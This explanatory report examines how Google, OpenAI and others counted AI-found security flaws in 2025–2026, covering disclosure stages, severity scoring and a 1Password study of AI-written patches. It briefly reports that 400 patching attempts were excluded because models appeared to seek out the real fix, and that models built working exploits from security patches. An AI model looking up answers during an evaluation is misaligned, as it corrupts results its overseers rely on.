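# AI developers' public claims of large vulnerability counts, 2025–2026

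## What is a vulnerability count a count of?

Between October 2025 and the end of 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several security startups announced that their AI systems had found or fixed large numbers of security flaws in real software. The number each company led with, its headline count, ranged from 72 fixes at Google to tens of thousands of suspected flaws at Anthropic. These counts are mostly not comparable, because a flaw passes through several stages between discovery and publication, and a company can count flaws at any of them.

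### Bugs, vulnerabilities and maintainers

A bug is an error that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a weakness, usually a bug but sometimes a design mistake or a careless default setting, that someone can exploit to do harm. For example, a calendar program has a bug if it puts Easter on the wrong Sunday, and a vulnerability if a specially made invitation can make it hand over the user's files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* classes a flaw as a vulnerability if it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. Under this definition, a suggestion for making the software harder to attack does not count as a vulnerability.

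Applying that definition takes judgement. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) use nearly the same definition for the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and take several pages to cover the hard cases. Flooding a server with traffic until it stops responding does not normally reveal a vulnerability in the server. An insecure default setting often counts as a vulnerability, though the Program expects decisions about default settings to be disputed more than others.

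Most of the AI companies' announcements concern open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The maintainers, who are responsible for a project, receive vulnerability reports, decide which are right, and accept or reject fixes. OpenSSF expects maintainers to handle security reports themselves in projects with five maintainers or fewer, and notes that small and medium-sized projects mostly have no trained security staff.

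### Why publication comes late

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not know about when someone finds it. Calling a flaw a zero-day does not mean that it is serious or that anyone has exploited it.

Publishing a zero-day as soon as it is found would inform attackers and maintainers on the same day. Finders usually avoid this through coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately and withhold the details until a fix exists or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, follows a common version of this practice. If the team reports a flaw on 1 March, the deadline is 30 May. If the vendor ships a fix on 10 April, the team publishes the details on 10 May, giving users 30 days to install it. If there is no fix by the deadline, the team publishes on 30 May unless the vendor commits to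 a fix within the following 14 days.

Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws based on experience. Before it set deadlines, its researchers had let vendors decide when to release fixes for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. With deadlines in place, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch by July 2025. The team also points to growing evidence that attackers find many of the same flaws on their own, in which case keeping them secret doesn't protect anyone.

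Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) extends that last argument. The company reasons that when one model can find a bug, other models increasingly can too, and that models also help to write fixes. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will therefore allow 30 days for those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Its earlier reports keep the 90-day limit. When the company announced the change, some serious flaws were already past that limit and still unpublished.

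### One flaw, stage by stage

Heron, an invented example, is a small open-source library that other programs use to open image files. Three volunteers maintain it. When a file's header gives an absurd width, a calculation in Heron goes wrong, so the library reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

When a company runs its model over the code and the model flags the error, the result is a candidate finding, a suspected flaw that no person has confirmed. Outsiders cannot see it. The number of candidates depends a good deal on how they are counted, since the model might flag the wrong calculation and the bad write separately, or reach the same error through four different test files. Anthropic counts every distinct crash or hypothesis that the model produced as a candidate, according to *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary to its public tally.

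Next, a person triages the finding by reproducing it, judging whether it is real and rating its severity. If the reviewer judges it real, it becomes a confirmed finding. The reviewer may be an employee, a paid outside firm or an independent expert, and the public usually sees only a total. Companies often also give a true positive rate, which is the share of reviewed findings that the reviewers judged real. The definition of "real" can be broad. Anthropic includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, because its reviewers decide before the maintainers have seen the findings.

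The company now decides when to write to Heron's volunteers, and the flaw counts as reported from the day it does. Companies often call such a flaw "disclosed", which can be misread as meaning that it is public. When Anthropic opened its tally in May 2026, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a public security mailing list, that "disclosed" meant Anthropic had told the maintainers, not the public. A reported flaw may also be unconfirmed. Anthropic (2026) sends some findings to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for unreviewed findings, and warns that these may contain false positives.

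A flaw is acknowledged when one of the volunteers replies privately to the report. This does not necessarily mean that anyone has confirmed a vulnerability, because OpenSSF advises maintainers to reply within a day or two, when they probably have not assessed the report. They later decide, also in private, whether it describes intended behaviour, an ordinary bug, a feature request or a vulnerability.

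Heron's volunteers agree that the flaw is real, write a fix in a private copy of the code and release a new version. The flaw is now patched upstream, and outsiders can see the changed code for the first time. They may not recognise it as a security fix. GitHub, which hosts a large share of open-source projects, warns in *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* that projects sometimes release such fixes without marking them. Attackers do study these changes, so Project Zero regards a public patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw. The patch does not protect users yet, because developers of other programs still have to include the new version of Heron and users have to install the updated programs. Willis (2025) of Project Zero argues that the flaw is fixed for the user only after that installation.

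The last step is to give the flaw a public identifier, commonly a CVE or a GHSA. A CVE (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the CVE Program's catalogue. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and the one most directly responsible for the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to assign one. A GHSA is the identifier of a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice that maintainers draft in private and publish when they choose. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, maintainers can also request a CVE from GitHub, which will reserve the number while the advisory is still private. One flaw may therefore have two identifiers, and a CVE described as "assigned" may not yet be public.

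The CVE Program counts flaws separately if maintainers can fix them independently. Heron's wrong calculation and the bad write it causes therefore share one CVE. Three other programs that contain a copy of Heron's code would share it too, but if they had made the same mistake in their own code, each should get its own CVE. Without any counting error, a scan of Heron and the three programs with copied code could report four candidates, or eight if it lists the calculation and the write separately, and all of them would fall under a single CVE. The assigning organisations may also merge, split or reject entries later.

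### From 1,000 candidates to 38 advisories

Suppose the company runs its model over 60 open-source projects, including Heron, and gets 1,000 candidates. Six months later, its records look like this.

| Stage | Findings | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | The model flagged them |
| Reviewed | 400 | Reviewers have not reached the other 600 |
| Confirmed | 300 | Reviewers rejected 100 |
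| Distinct and new | 250 | 50 repeated another finding or a known flaw |
| Reported | 200 | The company held back 50 to avoid swamping maintainers |
| Acknowledged | 140 | 60 reports have had no reply |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 110 | Maintainers judged 30 to be ordinary bugs or intended behaviour |
| Patched upstream | 80 | Maintainers are still working on 30 |
| In a published advisory | 38 | Maintainers shipped the other 42 fixes without one |

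The 38 published flaws carry 58 identifiers, since 34 have a GHSA, 24 have a CVE and 20 of them have both.

Based on these records, the company could truthfully announce that its model had flagged 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, or that experts had confirmed 300 findings with a true positive rate of 75%. It could also say that it had disclosed 200 vulnerabilities, that maintainers had fixed 80, or that 38 were on the public record. It could not honestly apply the 75% rate to all 1,000 candidates and claim 750 real vulnerabilities, because the rate describes only the 400 findings that somebody reviewed. If the reviewers began with the candidates that looked strongest, the true positive rate among the remaining 600 is probably lower. In addition, one in six of the confirmed findings was a duplicate.

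The smallest number is probably too low, because some of the 60 unanswered reports probably describe real flaws and the drop from 80 to 38 reflects only the maintainers' habits in writing advisories. A count of identifiers can be low because the model is weak, the volunteers are tired, or the count was taken early. Anthropic's actual tally narrowed similarly, from 37,966 candidates to 629 patched flaws as of 2 November 2026.

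### Severity

A company may also count only the most serious flaws, and that count depends on who rated them. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attack needs a user's help, into a score from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the bands for the versions now in use: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0 to 6.9, high from 7.0 to 8.9 and critical from 9.0. The NVD stresses that CVSS does not measure risk. When a vendor withholds information, the NVD assumes the worst case, so a flaw published with no details scores 10.0.

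People who score the same flaw often disagree. In the survey behind *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 85% of evaluators found CVSS inconsistent, though 80% still thought it useful. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a flaw that the security firm Wordfence and the NVD rated at different severity levels because they disagreed about whether an attack needs the user's help. It also cites a pair of Microsoft scores that differ although the descriptions match.

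The model might rate the Heron flaw critical, because writing past the end of memory can let an attacker run code. The reviewer, who managed only to crash the library, might rate it high. The maintainers might rate it medium, because they know that most programs run Heron in an isolated process. All three ratings are defensible. Anthropic records the model's, the outside firm's and the maintainer's ratings separately, and under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* it generally defers to the maintainer when it and the maintainer disagree. At the invented company, the model could have rated 150 of the 300 confirmed findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to nine of the 38 they published, and the company could honestly put either figure in a press release.

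### What an outsider can check

Companies tend to announce vulnerability counts while many of the flaws are still secret. The secrecy protects users, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell an accurate count from an inflated one on the day of the announcement.

One partial remedy is to list each flaw publicly within about a week of reporting it, which Project Zero has done as an experiment since July 2025. In November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* showed that the team had reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October and that the deadline would expire on 28 January 2027. It did not show what the flaw was or whether Apple agreed that it was one. A company can also publish a hash commitment, a fingerprint of the secret report that lets anyone check later that the text has not changed, but this does not show whether the report was correct.

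Some claims become checkable later. Anyone can look up in September a CVE that the company could only mention in March. But outsiders still can't recompute a true positive rate without seeing the findings that reviewers rejected, and when maintainers ship a fix without an advisory, there may be no public record linking the fix to the model that prompted it.

Three questions therefore apply to every announcement of this kind. Did the company count candidates, confirmed findings, reports, fixes or identifiers? Who confirmed the findings, and did they work for the company, for a firm it paid, or for the project that had the flaw? What did the company publish that others could check, either on the day of the announcement or after the deadlines had passed?

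## What did Google show for CodeMender's 72 security fixes?

On 6 October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs security flaws in existing code. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, wrote that their team had "upstreamed" 72 security fixes to open-source projects during six months of building the agent. Some of the projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Google published very little that readers could use to check the count, which should be easy to check because it comes from a late stage, when the changed code is already public.

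### How CodeMender writes a patch

CodeMender runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini models that reasons for longer before it answers. Given a flaw, the agent first looks for the root cause, using a debugger to follow the program as it runs and a code browser to search the source. It can also use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones crash it; differential testing, which compares how two versions of a program behave; and an SMT solver, which checks whether any input could satisfy a given set of conditions.

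Finding the root cause matters because a program often crashes in a different part of the code from the mistake. In one of Google's examples, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. The agent traced the problem to code elsewhere that mismanaged a stack of XML elements while reading a file. A patch at the point of the crash might have hidden the symptom without fixing the mistake. The final patch changed only a few lines, so the figure of 4.5 million lines refers to the code the agent had to search rather than the code it changed.

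The agent then writes a patch, and automatic checks test whether it fixes the root cause, keeps the program working correctly and follows the project's style. A separate critique tool, based on a language model, compares the old code with the new to find regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch. In another example, the critique tool found a change in how a rewritten function behaved, and the agent corrected it.

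At the time of the announcement, Google's own researchers reviewed every passing patch before submitting it. Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches the researchers rejected, or whether they edited any they accepted. The 72 fixes therefore came from an agent and a team of experts working together, and how much of the work the agent did alone is unknown.

### What is in the 72?

Popa and Flynn did not list the fixes. They named one project that CodeMender had worked on, the image library libwebp, but did not name the projects in their other examples. Anyone verifying the total would have to search the histories of unknown projects for changes that may not mention CodeMender.

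Google is more open about Big Sleep, its bug-finding agent, than about CodeMender. It lists Big Sleep's findings on a public issue tracker, so outsiders can count them and later compare them with the projects' own records. Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm, similarly listed 37 merged and 27 open code changes from the first week of OpenAI's Patch the Planet project. Listing CodeMender's fixes would have taken Google little effort, since nothing in a merged patch is secret.

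The announcement is also unclear about how many patches Google had submitted. Near the beginning, Popa and Flynn say that the team has upstreamed 72 fixes. Near the end, they say that it has "begun submitting patches" to critical libraries and that maintainers have accepted "many" of them. The most natural reading is that the 72 are the accepted part of a larger number, but the announcement doesn't give that number, so readers can't calculate the acceptance rate. Having 72 of 80 patches accepted would be a very good result, while 72 of 400 would mean that volunteers had spent a lot of time reviewing patches they didn't use.

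Google had published a success rate for an earlier AI patching system, which fixed 15% of the bugs in a private collection, according to a Google technical report cited by Meta (2025). Popa and Flynn gave no equivalent figure for CodeMender. They promised technical papers and reports "in the coming months", but Google's two main posts about CodeMender in July 2026 don't cite any.

It is also unclear whether each of the 72 fixes removed a vulnerability, because CodeMender both repairs known flaws and rewrites code to make future flaws harder to exploit. In parts of libwebp, it added annotations that specify how much memory each pointer may reach, which the compiler uses to add checks that stop the program from going out of bounds. Attackers had earlier used a buffer overflow in libwebp, CVE-2023-4863, to break into iPhones without any action by the owner. According to Popa and Flynn, the annotations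 would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated code.

Such hardening may well be worth more than several individual repairs, at least for users whose copy of libwebp was compiled with the checks switched on. But under OpenSSF's definition it does not fix a vulnerability. Popa and Flynn do not say whether the 72 "security fixes" include the libwebp work, or whether they would count it as one fix or several. They also don't give a CVE or severity for any of the 72, so the total could consist mostly of fixes for serious flaws or mostly of minor fixes and precautions.

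### What a count of fixes can prove

Even so, 72 accepted fixes are better evidence than 72 candidate findings, because each fix enters the project only if a maintainer, who usually does not work for the company, takes responsibility for it. A company can produce more candidates by running a model for longer. A finished fix also saves the maintainer from having to solve the problem.

Acceptance is limited evidence, though, because a maintainer can merge a sensible-looking change without deciding whether the old code was exploitable. Some maintainers may also be colleagues of the people who submit the patch, as with libwebp, which Google develops. A count of fixes is weak evidence of an agent's ability to find flaws, because somebody else may have found them. Popa and Flynn do not say who found the flaws behind the 72 fixes.

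Maintainers can also accept a patch that doesn't fully work. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model could build eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches. An incomplete fix may therefore help attackers find the flaw while even users who install the fix remain exposed.

### CodeMender in 2026

Google expanded CodeMender twice in July 2026. On 21 July it opened a preview to its cloud customers. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) write in *Now in preview* that this version scans a customer's code for flaws, tries to confirm each one by building an exploit in an isolated environment, and proposes a fix for a developer to approve. Because CodeMender now finds flaws as well as fixing them, a future total could combine flaws found with flaws fixed.

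On 29 July Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has run fuzzers on open-source projects since 2016 and found tens of thousands of bugs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, it passes the crash details and source code to CodeMender, which can attach a patch to the report. False alarms should be rare because the fuzzer has already reproduced the crash. Google sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and other projects can opt out.

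Neither post updates the figure of 72. Kilian and Ingram do not say how many patches the new system has produced or how many of them maintainers have accepted. They do say that each patch must compile, stop the crash and leave the project's functionality tests passing. Google engineers also review each proposed patch, but only as a "temporary measure" during the beta phase. If the engineers stop reviewing patches, much more will depend on the automatic tests.

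Research from outside Google suggests that tests of this kind let many bad patches through. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an experiment at Northwestern University with 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. Patches from the newest Claude model in the experiment stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests for the real fix only about 61% of the time. For one bug in the programming language PHP, the researchers compared two patches. One corrected the faulty logic, as the maintainers had. The other made PHP report an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both passed PHP's existing tests. CodeMender's critique tool might have caught the second patch, but Google has not said how often the tool catches such mistakes.

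Wheeler's OpenSSF guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, cites similar results from PatchBench, a set of 213 repair tasks in C and C++, the languages that the OSS-Fuzz system covers. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

### 1Password's study of difficult patches

A more pessimistic result came in August 2026 from 1Password, which makes password managers. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in open-source software, including Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose only flaws whose real fixes had touched several files, functions or code paths, and which had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

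Each model tried to patch each flaw 540 times, with 20 attempts at every combination of three working environments and nine prompts. In some environments the model had one try, while in others it could test and revise its patch. Some prompts included wrong information about the cause or the fix, to imitate developers who have misunderstood a bug. In total, the models produced 6,480 patches. The researchers then excluded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the real patch.

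In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary that the company revised after criticism, the remaining 6,080 patches fall into three groups:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left the program's other behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

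The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to fall into the first group. The most common failure was an incomplete repair. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 49.3% of patches left at least one route to the flaw open, often because the model focused on the route in the example it was given and missed a similar one nearby. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. For Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered certain characters out of the user's input before it reached an unsafe component, instead of replacing the component, which was the proper fix. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, a page of headline results, reports that robust fixes made up 17% of the total.

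The rate of clean fixes depended heavily on the quality of the prompt. It rose to 31% when the prompt contained only correct information. Yamashita (2026), in the Japanese outlet *ITmedia NEWS*, gives the rate as 24.7% when the prompt suggested no fix and 7.4% when it suggested a plausible but wrong one. The models sometimes followed the wrong suggestion even after their own tools had produced evidence against it.

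Trail of Bits objected that some of the study's prompts ordered the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the researchers left the models on default reasoning settings. Wheeler recounts that Trail of Bits' review found that 86% of the patches it examined blocked the example exploit. The reviewers acknowledged that this figure greatly overstates the share of full repairs, for the same reason that stopping a crash was too easy a test at Northwestern. Trail of Bits also had an interest in the result. Hussain (2026) points out in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that it was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet and the most recent former employer of all three of the study's authors. Hussain, who also used to work there, criticises the study herself for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research.

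A more basic problem is that the two models under test also graded the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points to the paper's own finding that the automatic grades agreed with human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 patches brought back a known kernel bug, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. Such errors make the models look better than they were, so the true rate of clean fixes could be below 26% as well as above it. The study also has no human baseline. The Linux case suggests that one would be useful, because the kernel maintainers' first official fix contained the same bug, which they corrected in their next change. Their mistake also shows that a merged fix isn't necessarily correct.

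The 26% figure may not apply to CodeMender. 1Password did not test CodeMender or any other Gemini-based system, and CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the researchers also left out stronger models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The six flaws were deliberately difficult, while many of Google's 72 fixes may have needed only a line or two of code. CodeMender also has its own analysis tools, and nobody deliberately gave it wrong advice.

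The two numbers also measure different things, because 1Password counted every attempt and Google counted only patches that had passed its automatic checks and been accepted by its reviewers and the maintainers. An agent that produced clean fixes 26% of the time could still supply 72 good patches from about 277 attempts if someone discarded the other 205. At 1Password's cost of $2 to $3 per attempt, the computing would cost about $550 to $830. Google could easily afford to discard most of what CodeMender wrote, so the 72 fixes are compatible with almost any success rate. How reliably Google's checks and reviewers separated good patches from bad ones matters more than that rate, and Popa and Flynn give no figures for it.

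## What did OpenAI show for Aardvark and Codex Security?

OpenAI announced Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code, on 30 October 2025, about three weeks after Google announced CodeMender. It claimed ten flaws with CVEs, fewer results than Google had claimed, and did not list them. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and listed vulnerability identifiers that anyone can look up. The same post reported 10,561 high-severity findings, which nobody outside OpenAI and its customers can check.

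### How Aardvark looks for flaws

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent ran on GPT-5 and worked in four stages. It first read a project's whole repository, meaning its code and change history, and wrote a threat model, which describes what the software has to protect and who might attack it. For Heron, the invented image library, the threat model would probably note that image files can come from strangers.

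The agent then checked each commit, or saved change to the code, against the threat model and the rest of the repository. When a customer first connected a repository, it also checked old commits, so it could flag a mistake a Heron volunteer had made years before. Next, it tried to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. For Heron, it might build the library there and open an image with an absurd width. Finally, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote a patch, Aardvark scanned it for problems, and a person decided whether to use it.

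Aardvark read code and wrote and ran tests, much as a human researcher does, rather than relying on fuzzing. This should help it find mistakes that never make a program crash. For instance, a fuzzer would probably miss a mistake that lets one user of a website see another's files, because nothing crashes. Such mistakes are also harder to confirm automatically, because whether an access check is wrong depends on what the developers intended. OpenAI did not say what the agent does with a finding it can't trigger. When it described the sandbox again in March 2026, it wrote that the agent tests findings there "where possible", so customers probably also see findings that were not confirmed in the sandbox.

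### The 92% benchmark

OpenAI's most precise evidence in October was a test on what it called "golden" repositories, in which Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities. This figure is Aardvark's recall, the share of existing flaws it finds. OpenAI did not name the repositories, so nobody else can repeat the test or run another tool on the same code.

OpenAI also didn't say how many flaws the repositories contained, so the precision of its 92% figure is unknown. The 95% confidence interval for the agent's true recall would be about 75% to 98% if it found 23 of 25 flaws, and about 90% to 94% if it found 920 of 1,000. Recall on even a large sample would be a poor guide to recall on other software if the flaws were unusually easy to find. Planted flaws may be more obvious than natural ones, and the model's training data may have described the known ones. OpenAI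 did not say how many flaws were planted and how many were already known.

The biggest gap in OpenAI's results is the missing false-positive rate. OpenAI wrote that the result demonstrated "real-world effectiveness", but recall alone can't show that because it doesn't account for false alarms. If the golden repositories held 100 flaws and Aardvark found 92 of them, it could have raised 100 alerts, almost all of them correct, or 1,000 alerts, about nine in ten of them false.

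OpenAI wrote that it had reported "numerous" flaws to open-source projects and that ten of them had received CVEs. It didn't say how many flaws it had reported, so readers couldn't tell what fraction received CVEs.

### 10,561 findings in customers' code

On 6 March 2026, OpenAI relaunched the agent as Codex Security and opened it to more customers. The company wrote that over the previous 30 days, the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in beta customers' repositories and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings.

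The critical findings amount to about 0.07% of the commits and the high-severity findings to about 0.9%, or roughly one serious finding for every 106 commits combined. OpenAI said critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits, and took this as a sign that the agent finds real security problems while "minimizing noise to reviewers".

A low rate of alerts gives developers fewer alerts to read, but it doesn't measure how many are right. A program that picked 792 of the 1.2 million commits at random would have the same rate of 0.07%, and nearly all of its alerts would be wrong. A program could also have a low rate because it missed most of the real flaws. Measuring accuracy requires someone to review the findings, which need not be expensive or reveal any customer's code. If outside experts reviewed 100 findings chosen at random and judged 80 of them real, OpenAI could report with reasonable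 confidence that between 71% and 87% of all the findings were real.

OpenAI gave no such figure. It wrote that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% during the beta, findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%, and noise in one case by 84%. These improvements are hard to interpret without the starting values. A halved false positive rate could have gone from 80% to 40%, which would still waste a lot of developers' time, or from 10% to 5%, which would be excellent.

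The agent also seems to have assigned the severities itself. Customers can correct a rating, but OpenAI did not say how many had done so. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, which describes work with OpenAI's models a few months later, models rate everything as critical unless they have explicit guidance. Codex Security gets guidance from its threat model, so its ratings may be more accurate.

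OpenAI's own figures give some reason to doubt this count. In October it had written that around 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. At that rate, about 14,400 of 1.2 million commits would introduce bugs, and most bugs are not vulnerabilities, let alone serious ones. Yet the agent reported 11,353 serious vulnerabilities. Some of them may have been old flaws that turned up when customers first connected their repositories, or the customers' code may have been worse than average. Many of the findings may also have been wrong, duplicated or rated too severely.

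The 10,561 are candidate findings, in the terms used for Heron, and a machine had tested some of them. They are in private code, and outsiders will probably never see them. They are separate from the open-source flaws that OpenAI described in the same post, although The Hacker News (2026) conflated the two.

### Checking the CVEs

The open-source flaws are easier to check. OpenAI wrote that fourteen CVEs "have been assigned with dual reporting on two", and its appendix listed sixteen identifiers in five projects as examples.

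| Project | CVEs | Made public | Credited with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS, an encryption library | 3 | July 2025 | OpenAI's security team for two, David Aitel for one |
| Thorium, a malware analysis framework | 7 | September 2025 | OpenAI Security Research |
| GnuPG, an encryption program | 2 | January 2026 | OpenAI Security Research |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2 | January 2026 | The startup Aisle for both, and Metadust for one of them |
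| Gogs, a server for hosting code | 2 | February 2026 | OpenAI Security Research |

The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that OpenAI counted fourteen flaws as its own and added two that others had also reported. The two would be the OpenSSL flaws, for which *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) credits other people and does not name OpenAI. Without them, the count is exactly fourteen. OpenAI may well have found both flaws independently, but outsiders can't confirm this because it published no dates for its reports to OpenSSL.

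The three GnuTLS flaws and the seven Thorium flaws were already public when OpenAI made its October announcement. They are probably the ten CVEs that OpenAI mentioned without naming. If so, it could have listed them all without putting anyone at risk.

Public records therefore confirm that the flaws were real and that OpenAI's staff reported fourteen of them, if Aitel counts as staff (OpenAI names him among Aardvark's contributors). They are weaker evidence that the agent found the flaws. OpenAI's outbound disclosure policy covers flaws found by its AI systems, by its engineers by hand, or by fuzzing, and a credit to "OpenAI Security Research" could mean any of these. The evidence is clearest for one of the Gogs flaws. GitHub's *Gogs Vulnerable to 2FA Bypass via Recovery Code* (2026) includes a timeline in which OpenAI says the flaw was found using GPT-5.

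OpenAI's claim to have discovered the three GnuTLS flaws is the most doubtful. It listed them all as "discovered by Codex Security", a name the product did not have until March 2026. The developers' release notes, relayed in Coopersmith's *gnutls 3.8.10 fixes 4 CVEs* (2025), credited Google's OSS-Fuzz with spotting one of the flaws and OpenAI with reporting it. The timeline for another, in *Gnutls* (2025), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, shows that the software company Red Hat received the report on 15 April 2025. That was nearly four months before OpenAI released GPT-5, the model that Aardvark ran on, though an early version of the agent may have used another model or an unreleased GPT-5.

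The flaws were also less severe than the post suggests. OpenAI wrote that it had reported "critical vulnerabilities" to widely used projects. GnuTLS's developers rated one of the three flaws in their software medium and the other two low. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency that makes Thorium, gave Thorium's flaws medium scores. One of them let a stranger send unlimited verification emails to a user whose account was waiting for approval. Counting an OpenSSL flaw that the project rated moderate, at least eleven of the sixteen flaws were medium or lower.

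Other flaws were more serious. *GnuPG security release* (James, 2026) warns that attackers could very likely use one of the GnuPG flaws to run code remotely. OpenSSL rated its other flaw high severity, and GitHub gave the same rating to the Gogs flaw found with GPT-5.

OpenAI named seven open-source projects in the post itself, but only GnuTLS, Gogs and Thorium appear in the appendix. OpenAI gave no identifiers for its reports to OpenSSH, libssh, PHP or Chromium. Those reports may have led to silent fixes, or the maintainers may still have been working on them in March.

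### A disclosure policy without deadlines

How soon outsiders can check a claim like this depends partly on the finder's disclosure policy. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI said it would leave its disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because it expected AI to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, and maintainers might need more time to fix them properly. Anthropic later shortened its deadlines in response to the same trend.

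OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), updated in September, requires a security engineer to review every report from an automated system before OpenAI sends it. The reports to open-source projects are therefore confirmed findings, unlike most of the 10,561, although the reviewer works for OpenAI. OpenAI normally publishes a flaw only if the maintainer explicitly agrees. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainer doesn't respond or act, the law requires it, or publication is essential to protect people. The policy also allows OpenAI to deviate from any of these rules.

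In practice, the wait between a report and a fix or publication has depended on the maintainers. GnuPG's developers received OpenAI's report on 18 January 2026 and released a fix nine days later. The GnuTLS flaw became public 85 days after Red Hat received the report. OpenAI sent the GPT-5 finding to Gogs on 6 August 2025, and it became public six months later. The other Gogs report dates from 5 August, and GitHub's *Unauthenticated File Upload in Gogs* (2026) appeared on 17 February.

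Under a standard 90-day deadline, the details of both Gogs flaws would have been due in early November 2025, a few days after the Aardvark announcement. Waiting may have been better for Gogs's users, especially if the small project had no fix ready, but outsiders had to wait three months longer to check part of OpenAI's claim. If a maintainer never agrees to publish and OpenAI does not use one of its exceptions, outsiders may never be able to check that part of the claim.

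Even without setting deadlines, OpenAI could publish the project name and date for each report, as Google's Project Zero does, or a hash commitment to the report's text. Readers would then know how many reports OpenAI meant by "numerous" and could see how many had led to a fix a year later.

### From findings to fixes

OpenAI put more emphasis on repairs in *Daybreak* (2026), a June announcement about its wider cybersecurity programme. OpenAI reported that Codex Security had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had classified over 500,000 as fixed. The announcement's graphic showed only the larger number, as "500K+ Fixed findings".

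OpenAI did not explain how the software decides that a finding is fixed. A finding might disappear because a developer repaired the flaw, because somebody deleted the file, or because the agent, whose behavior varies between runs, failed to flag the same code again. A false alarm could disappear in any of these ways. The 70,000 findings that people marked are better evidence, since somebody presumably thought they were worth dealing with, but OpenAI did not say whether those people judged them to be vulnerabilities. It also did not give the total number of findings or the number that customers rejected.

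On the same day, OpenAI described several smaller searches by its own researchers and partners. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of possible problems in the Linux kernel and automatically produced 24 working exploits that give an ordinary user more privileges, and eight that leak kernel information. Researchers had also confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in the operating system FreeBSD and found more than ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser. A working exploit is much stronger evidence than an alert, but OpenAI was withholding many of the details until maintainers had fixed the flaws, so outsiders could not yet check most of these counts either.

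### Patch the Planet's first week

That announcement was mainly about Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI pays security researchers to work with open-source maintainers. Most of the researchers come from Trail of Bits, the firm that later criticised 1Password's study of AI patches. They search for flaws with OpenAI's models, check the results by hand, and write patches. Participating projects include the programming languages Python and Go and the data transfer tool curl.

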